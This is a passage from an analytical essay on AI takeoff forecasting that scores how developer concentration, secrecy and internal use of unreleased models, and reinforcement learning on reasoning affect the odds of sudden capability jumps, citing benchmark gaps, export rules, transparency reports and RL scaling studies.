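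Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a record low of 6 percent from Bloomberg's research arm, which had found an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, also a record low. These percentages come from different sets of tests, and a test on which both sides score near the maximum will always show a small gap. They are consistent with some narrowing during 2026, but can't be converted into months.

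### Many contributors or a few large bets

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that no single AI project was likely to leap ahead of everyone else, because progress in most fields comes from many modest improvements by many different groups. Each group finds only a small part of what it uses and gets the rest from others, by buying it, copying it or hiring people who know it. To overtake the world, one project would have to improve faster by itself than all the others combined, which companies and cities rarely if ever do.

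Suppose five equal developers each make a fifth of the field's discoveries and keep every discovery secret for a year. Each then has a fifth of a year's progress, or 2.4 months, that its rivals lack. A developer that made half of all discoveries would have six months' progress that its rivals lacked, and it would need to keep its discoveries secret for 20 years to have ten years' worth. Concentration can therefore explain leads of a few months, but a jump of ten years needs something more, such as one discovery that is worth years of progress by itself.

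People who expect lumpy progress think frontier AI's largest training runs are a source of it. A run can cost so much that only a few companies can afford one, and they can't afford many. Fewer attempts mean fewer intermediate models, and each attempt may be much bigger than the one before. A company that spent ten times as much as anyone else could skip several steps that a more crowded industry would have taken, much as Brunel did with the *Great Eastern*.

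So far, developers have not spent their compute in this way. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other developers. A company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. Releases have also been frequent. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in less than nine months with several models in between, and the largest gain from one to the next was about four points on the index, or three and a half months of progress. At the current rate, a jump of ten years would be 140 points, compared with 33 points for all the progress from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

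Competition among the leading companies also fits Hanson's argument better than the alternative. The highest score has moved between OpenAI and Google at least four times since December 2024. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 155.9. Two weeks later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. If any of the three companies had made a discovery worth years of progress by then, it had not used it in a public model.

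The close race between frontier companies is weaker evidence against a jump than it seems. Hanson had many contributors in mind, but three or four companies do most of the visible work at the frontier. They use similar chips, read the same papers and hire from one another, which could keep them level even if their progress came in large steps. Close rivals also limit how long a lead lasts, but not how large a step the leader can take. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI showed that training models to reason worked. If the original idea had been worth ten years of progress, fast followers would not have made that first step any smaller. Rivals reduce the chance of a jump mainly by making it more likely that someone builds a weaker version first.

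### What a fixed lead is worth when progress speeds up

A lead of four months means more when AI is improving quickly. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, tends to grow by doubling, so the leader's advantage is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If time horizons double every seven months, as they did on the long-run trend up to early 2025, a model with a four-month lead has a horizon about 1.5 times as long as its follower's. If they double every 3.6 months, the rate in late 2026, the ratio is about 2.2. When the leader's model can handle 20-hour tasks, a follower four months behind can handle tasks of about 13 hours at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. With an eight-month lead, the ratio is 2.2 at the slower rate and 4.7 at the faster one.

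A lead of a few months could therefore become a large gap in ability without getting any longer. But for a four-month lead to equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate, AI would have to be improving 30 times as fast as before. Concentration could produce a jump in this way only if research had already sped up enormously.

Followers might also catch up faster, because AI could help every company speed up some of the tasks that keep followers behind, such as working out how a rival's method works. Other tasks, such as building data centres, will probably take about as long as they do now.

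### Chip rules and distillation

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls.

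Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre if they know that it will give significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's fleet. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

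Chinese developers are at the same time losing a second source of help, distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder to do with their models. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same skills from scratch. It narrows the gap but is unlikely to put the follower ahead, because the stronger model has to exist first.

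Both measures seem to be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Yearly releases would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six, which alone would add about three months to its average lag.

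Developers can get around some of this. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. The rule may also change after public comment. But for now, the gap between American and Chinese developers is more likely to widen than to narrow. A wider gap would not make the top of the industry more concentrated, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta keep one another close without Chinese rivals.

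### The two scores

For jumps, concentration scores 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose, as a rough guess, that among technologies that made a ten-year jump, 30 percent had one project far in front, 50 percent had a few close rivals and 20 percent had many, and that among technologies that never jumped, the figures were 15, 50 and 35 percent. One dominant project would then score 2, a few close rivals exactly 1, and many rivals about 0.6. The guesses could be some way off, but a few close rivals are common in industries that improve smoothly. Airbus and Boeing make nearly all large airliners, which have improved in small steps for decades.

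Frontier AI now clearly consists of a few close rivals. A score of 1.2 would have been defensible at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was about seven months ahead. The score should rise to 1.5 or more if one developer stays a year ahead on private tests through several rounds of releases, or if a merger or government project combines most of the leading developers' chips. It should also rise if developers start putting most of their research compute into one enormous run. It should fall to about 0.8 if open models come within two months of the best models on private tests.

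Concentration scores 1.2 for pace, slightly in favour of faster progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole, and they have room to continue. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80 percent after five. The score is not higher because this growth mostly keeps progress going at its present rate. But a large company that finds a better way of doing research can apply it to more than a million chips at once, while a small developer would first have to raise the money.

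This advantage is temporary, because once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double annually, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. If they reach that limit before takeoff, the pace score should drop below 1.

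## Scoring secrecy and the internal use of unreleased models

Rankings of AI developers cover only released models, and the leading companies use stronger ones internally. Secrecy about those models and how they were built has three effects, which people often confuse. First, it makes gradual progress look like sudden jumps to outsiders, without changing the progress itself. Second, it slows the spread of methods, which lets a leader pull further ahead and could help bring about a real jump. Third, it leads developers to repeat one another's work, which slows the whole field.

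### Steps, leads and repeated work

Suppose a company's best internal model gains one point a month on a capability index, and the company releases its best model every January and July. Its staff see a small gain each month, while its customers see no change for six months and then a sudden six-point jump. A regulator relying in late June on a test from January would underestimate the best internal model by almost six points.

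The AI Impacts survey would not have counted these releases as jumps, because its method subtracts the time since the previous data point. Six months of progress after a six-month wait does not count as a jump. If internal progress is steady, the public record can get ahead of its trend only when the company shortens its release delay. If a company's public models usually trail its internal ones by six months, releasing its newest model immediately would put the record six months ahead. Ordinary delays can therefore explain apparent jumps of some months, but not jumps of close to ten years.

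Keeping methods secret can give a developer a real lead, and that lead grows faster if the developer also does its research with a model that nobody else has. If the model doubles the leader's pace while rivals continue as before, the leader gains another 12 months on them each year. The leader may still build every intermediate version, so a long lead is not itself a jump, but it removes the close rivals who make small steps more likely.

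How much repeated work slows progress depends on how much eventually gets out. Suppose five equal developers all need the same ten discoveries. If they divide the work and share the results, each has to find only two instead of all ten. If each learns half of what the other four find, it advances at 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the rate it would alone, compared with 5 times under full sharing. A delay slows progress less than a permanent secret does, because rivals still get the discovery and waste only the effort they put into finding it again. Secrecy can also speed progress, because a company will spend more on a discovery that it can keep to itself for a while, which is the usual argument for patents.

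### What developers publish

The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose the computation used in a model's final training run. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. The French company Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five.

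Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025 and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, the last of which scored 14. They also had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Many of the questions, such as those about water use and how companies handle customer data, have no bearing on takeoff.

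Training data and training compute, which do bear on it, were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Developers of open-weight models are not necessarily more forthcoming, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with a full account of its training data.

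Companies have a commercial reason to withhold such things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said its purpose was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". At least one leading developer therefore believes that its rivals have not yet worked out everything it knows.

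### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case of a company holding back a model. Most Anthropic employees could use an early version by late February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not offer it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic's public flagship remained an Opus model until June, when Claude Fable 5 replaced it. The public therefore waited at least three months longer than Anthropic's staff for a comparable improvement.

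Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index (AECI). A line fitted through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Nine days after announcing it, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 for general use, which scored only one point above the line. At the earlier rate of progress, ordinary customers were thus about four months behind Mythos Preview.

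Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, compared the best internal and public Anthropic models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about five points. That is more than four months of progress at the old rate, but only about two months at Anthropic's more recent rate of 29 points a year. The gap varied. Two of the internal models score 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than public models from the same time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) converts that lead into three weeks of progress.

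The 2026 delays look no longer than the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later, in March 2023. The 2026 delays matter more because companies now use unreleased models to do research, and because AI advances more in each month of delay.

A comparison of scores also leaves out how much computing power a company can use on its own model. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a developer with the most that a $200-a-month subscriber could use in the same time. The research run uses 31 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the subscriber about three million. Insiders could therefore use about ten times as many tokens even if both had the same model.

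### Anthropic's curve with and without the internal models

METR published scores for several unreleased Anthropic models, dated by when most employees could first use them, so the company's progress can be compared as outsiders and insiders saw it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding these internal models to the announced ones raises the estimated pace of progress since late 2025 from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. With only the announced models, one can argue that progress took a single step up at Mythos Preview and then continued at the old rate, but the later internal models score too high to fit that account.

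The internal models do not rule out a step altogether. dprkay fitted a line with a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope afterwards, and it matched the data quite well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after staff got the early version.

| Models on the chart | Account that fits | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|---|
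| Announced only | One step at Mythos Preview, then the old slope | about 1 |
| Announced and internal | No step, steeper slope | about 1.9 |
| Announced and internal | One step, then a steeper slope | 1.63 to 1.69 |

Someone who saw only the public models could have taken 2026 as modest evidence for jumps and no evidence of a faster pace. Including the internal models reverses most of that reading. Even the step, if it was one, was worth only about five months of progress, while the standard used here for a jump is ten years. All of this evidence comes from one company's scores on an index it calculates itself, and dprkay warns that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

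### The argument that research could accelerate unseen

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for worrying about what happens inside AI companies. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and starts from the fact that the most advanced systems always exist first inside that organisation. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so the obvious use for a very capable new system is to automate their work. The company that is furthest ahead then has the best automated researchers, which puts it further ahead.

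Releasing the best system becomes less attractive as this goes on, because competitors learn from a release what is possible. Stix and colleagues expect companies to release less and to use some systems only internally. Governments and the public learn about AI progress largely from releases, so they could miss a rapid series of improvements until one company had gained enormous economic or political power. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that very little was publicly known about how companies used their models internally, so in 2025 their argument rested mostly on incentives.

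By December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had more evidence for this argument. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, predicts that the gap will widen because release delays will grow and because, as progress speeds up, the same delay will mean a larger difference in ability. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and train the model for customers' tasks that are of no use in AI research, such as making slides. This work takes staff and computing power away from building the next model. Patel would forbid developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for 90 days.

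The need for revenue is the main reason to doubt that companies will stop releasing their best models. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. That revenue pays for computing power. A company that kept its best model to itself would be selling a product little better than an open-weight model, and it would have to persuade investors to fund research they could not see. It could do this for a few months, or perhaps longer if a government were paying.

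### Leaks, departing staff and quick imitation

The existence of powerful unreleased models has not stayed secret. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control of it was widening dangerously fast. According to Parekh, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. Information leaked earlier in the year described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models, code-named Capybara and larger than the Opus models.

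Leaks like these reveal that something exists, but not how well it works or how to build it. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising system called Q*, an early stage of the project behind o1. Rivals learned little from that. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but hid its detailed reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, then released R1 and described its training method in January 2025. R1 came 14 months after the leak but only four months after the o1 preview. OpenAI may have needed part of the ten months before that preview to make the idea work.

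A company can learn more from researchers it hires from a competitor than from news stories. In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by May 2026 its Muse Spark was within four months of the best public model. Meta also had computing power equal to about a million H100s, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed.

Open models usually follow closed ones within months, but this is a poor test of the Apollo argument because every such case starts with a release. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked and roughly what to aim for, and a developer that distils a rival's model needs access to its answers. If a company uses a model only internally, rivals have neither that knowledge nor that access.

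Early signs also suggest that internal models help some companies more than others. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, partly because Anthropic's best internal models are more helpful. If this is right, a lead can grow even when rivals know roughly what the leader is doing.

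Leaks may become rarer as companies automate research. A project that now needs hundreds of researchers might need only a few dozen people directing thousands of AI agents. A company can monitor everything an agent writes and delete its memory afterwards, which it can't do with employees. Data centres would still be visible in satellite images, but it would be hard to tell from the images whether the chips were serving customers or designing the next model.

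### Disclosure rules and outside assessments

California has gone furthest in requiring companies to report on internal use, through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law's full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also summarize their assessments of these internal risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months by default. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

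These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and they cover risk rather than ability. A developer could truthfully report that the risk of catastrophe was low without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed. SB 53 also requires a fuller report on each new model, but only when the company makes the model available to others.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including how they use it to develop other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the European market, so a company might not have to report a model it uses only for its own research. Stix and colleagues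 reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover internal use, so a regulator willing to read the word that way might not need a new law.

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is too late, because thieves could steal it or staff could misuse it while it is still secret. It wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use and to disclose any they found. Anthropic has since given METR access to a good deal of private information. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, which suggests that a company's own account is not enough.

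Anthropic's next report, in August, had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, which outsiders could not have learned from the public version.

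Assessments of this kind can reveal the rate of progress in unreleased models with a delay of weeks instead of months. The chart with the internal models came out in early November and included a model that staff had been using since late September. But METR depends on companies to give it access and to approve what it publishes.

### How abrupt a hidden acceleration could look

Suppose a company stops releasing its best models for T years, during which its internal progress runs at r times the old rate, and then releases everything at once. By the AI Impacts method, the public record jumps by

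(r − 1) × T years

even though the company never made a sudden gain. For the jump to look like ten years of progress, the pace and the length of the silence would have to be:

| Hidden pace, as a multiple of the old one | Silence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years |
| 11 | 1 year |
| 41 | 3 months |

With Anthropic's recent figures, progress at 1.9 times the old rate and four months without a release, the apparent jump would be between three and four months. Secrecy alone therefore cannot make present progress look like a ten-year jump. It could if the leading company released nothing for a year while progressing at 11 times the old rate. The next release would then look to the public like the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, while the company's staff would have seen dozens of models, each a little better than the one before.

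A takeoff like that would be fast without containing a jump. A government that had been planning around last year's models would be unprepared either way, but the difference matters for prediction. A forecaster who expects a jump should look for a discovery worth years of progress, while one who expects a hidden acceleration should look for changes in the speed of research and in how long companies hold models back.

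### Scores for jumps and pace

Secrecy scores 1.2, slightly in favour of a jump. As a rough guess, 30 percent of the technologies that made a ten-year jump came from projects that guarded their methods and prototypes about as closely as AI developers do, compared with 25 percent of the technologies that never jumped. The first nuclear weapon came from a secret project, but Brunel built the *Great Eastern* beside the Thames in public view. Drug and chip companies also guard their methods closely, but their products mostly improve in small steps. The score reflects only the chance that a real lead grows large enough to leave the leader without close rivals. Progress that looks sudden only because earlier systems were kept secret gets no weight, since a jump means a sudden gain by the best system anywhere, whether or not the public has seen it. This score would raise a 10 percent starting chance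 of a jump to about 12 percent.

The jump score should rise to 1.5 if a developer keeps its best models to itself for a year or more, or if the average gap between internal and public models reaches a year's progress at the current rate. A score of 2 would also require evidence that rivals had stopped catching up. The jump score should return to 1 if developers publish their internal models' scores every few months, or if a rule like Patel's becomes law.

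Secrecy scores 0.9 for pace, slightly against faster progress. Developers certainly repeat some of one another's work, but rivals have usually caught up within months, so the loss is probably small. A company's speed-up from using an unreleased model in its own research could easily outweigh that loss, but it belongs with AI's contribution to research, and counting it here too would count the same evidence twice.

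The pace score should fall to about 0.8 if followers slip more than a year behind on private tests, which would suggest they must rediscover most of what the leaders know. It should rise to 1 if the leading companies go back to publishing their training methods.

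## Scoring reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the method behind o1 and R1, is a round of training after the usual training on text. The model writes attempts at problems, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This method matters for the criterion of direct optimisation because it affects which abilities developers train for and which they get by accident.

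### How the training works

The starting point is a base model, a network that has so far only learned to predict text, a stage known as pre-training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek continued from there with a model named R1-Zero:

1. Take a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical answer or a programming task with a set of tests.
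2. Have the model write several complete attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
3. Give each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Compare each reward with the rest of the group.
5. Adjust the network slightly, so that attempts that beat the group average become more probable and the others less probable.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the group-relative advantage:

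Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. If the model gets two of eight attempts right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success has a bigger effect than a common one.

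If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, then every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts. A problem the model solves one time in ten produces at least one success in about 81 percent of groups, while a problem it solves one time in a thousand does so in fewer than 2 percent. The model therefore learns first from problems it can already solve occasionally, and progresses to harder ones from there.

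DeepSeek scored the final answer and whether the response followed the required format, but not the reasoning. It adjusted the model 10,400 times, each time using 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

### From o1 to teams of agents

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1 with results from the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. In competitive programming, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more time on each problem.

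R1-Zero improved by about as much. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning, which gave it no human-written solutions to imitate. Its answers grew longer, and it started checking its work and trying other approaches. But it also mixed English and Chinese within answers and did poorly at general writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, adding examples of readable reasoning, general training data and a second round of reinforcement learning. The company released the models and the training method in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version of the paper by Guo and colleagues.

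Developers then put far more computing power into the method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the computation used in pre-training. OpenAI increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

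They also let models think for longer. Noam Brown, one of the main contributors to o1, now works on teams of agents. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*), he explained that models do better the longer they think, but users will not wait years for an answer. Many agents working in parallel use computing power less efficiently than one agent with the full context, but they finish sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, after working for 88 hours.

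### Resemblances to engineering and to evolution

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is ordinary engineering in one respect, because developers directly reward the working programs and correct answers they want. Pre-training was less direct. It rewarded predicting the next word, and models learned to solve problems as a by-product. Christiano expected smooth progress on whatever a process optimises, and surprises elsewhere.

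Reinforcement learning also resembles natural selection, in that developers select for results and find out afterwards what they have made. Nobody at DeepSeek designed R1-Zero's habit of checking its own work, and its use of the word "wait" while reconsidering a solution increased suddenly partway through training. The feedback also carries very little information. An attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens and be marked only right or wrong, much as an animal's whole life yields only a number of surviving offspring. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

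Reinforcement learning on reasoning resembles evolution less than it first appears to. Mutations arise whether or not they help, while each training step adjusts billions of the model's parameters in a direction that would have made its successful attempts more likely. For predicting jumps in capability, what developers reward matters more than their ignorance of how the model works.

Reinforcement learning was also a new method, and its arrival alone may have caused a jump. Percentage scores are a poor measure of jumps, including the apparently enormous one on the AIME, because models pass quickly through the middle of the range once they can do typical problems. The AIME jump also had an intermediate step, o1-preview, which scored 45 percent. On Epoch AI's broader index, the full o1 scored about 13 points more in December 2024 than the best model of that June. At 14 points a year, that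 gain would take about eleven months. It came in six, so o1 was about five months ahead of trend. If the earlier rate was only seven points a year, o1 was about 16 months ahead, which is still far short of ten years.

A new method might still have sped up progress from then on without causing a jump. That depends partly on whether the training can create abilities or only bring out those that pre-training already produced.

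### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

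1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If a trained model solves problems that its base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts, training has probably added a new ability. If the base model also solves them when given that many attempts, training has mostly made existing successes more frequent.

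Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using several model families with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

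Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10 percent of the time, while a trained version solves one of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. The trained version averages 45 percent on a single attempt, compared with 10 percent for the base model. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained version will solve only one.

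Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it had solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution contained valid reasoning.

Several later experiments complicate this finding. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) trained tiny models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. They pre-trained the models on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning at various levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning raised the score with one attempt but not with 128, as in the earlier study. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations,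 raised the score with 128 attempts on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. Training only on much harder problems did not have this effect.

If this holds for large models, both sides are partly right. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pre-training had covered heavily, so reinforcement learning had little to add.

When every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, which helps explain why models learn so little from very hard problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by showing a model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty problems that it rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, then resuming reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the score with 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base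 model's, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary reinforcement learning. Like distillation, this mainly helps companies that are behind, since the company with the best model would need human experts or some other source of solutions.

Reinforcement learning sometimes widens the range of problems a model can solve, even without a teacher. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on an unrelated planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. Its score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. On most mathematics tests, however, they saw the same narrowing Yue and colleagues reported.

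Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen is a small sample, since a strategy that the base model uses 4 percent of the time has about an even chance of not appearing. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that changing how often a system picks each of its existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

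Agents that use tools show small gains too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained search agent solved 81 percent of the questions in one category at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77 percent for its base model. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model did not, but failed one that the base model solved.

These experiments used far smaller models and much shorter training than frontier developers use, so they may understate what those developers can achieve. The distinction between new and existing abilities is also partly a matter of degree. A model that picks words at random would eventually write any proof, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can do. If a model would need a billion attempts to find a solution, it lacks the ability for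 practical purposes.

Small gains in per-step reliability can also greatly raise success on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 36 percent of the time. At 99.8 percent per step, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time. An agent could therefore go from failing at most long tasks to finishing most of them without learning any new kind of step. A smooth improvement could have abrupt effects in this way, which resembles the idea that human culture took off once copying became accurate enough.

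The evidence mostly favours gradual progress, though. Reinforcement learning builds on what a model can nearly do, which depends on pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models of a given size that had more pre-training did better at puzzles after training on worked examples, so they began reinforcement learning from a stronger position. If each round of reinforcement learning can reach only a little further than the last, a very large gain from it alone would be surprising.

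### How performance grows with more training

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance changes as reinforcement learning continues. They found that an S-shaped curve describes it well:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems that the model solves after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the share it solves at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper's best method has a B of about 2. At that value, the model achieves 20 percent of the possible gain at half of C_mid and 80 percent at twice C_mid, so most of the improvement comes during a fourfold increase in computation.

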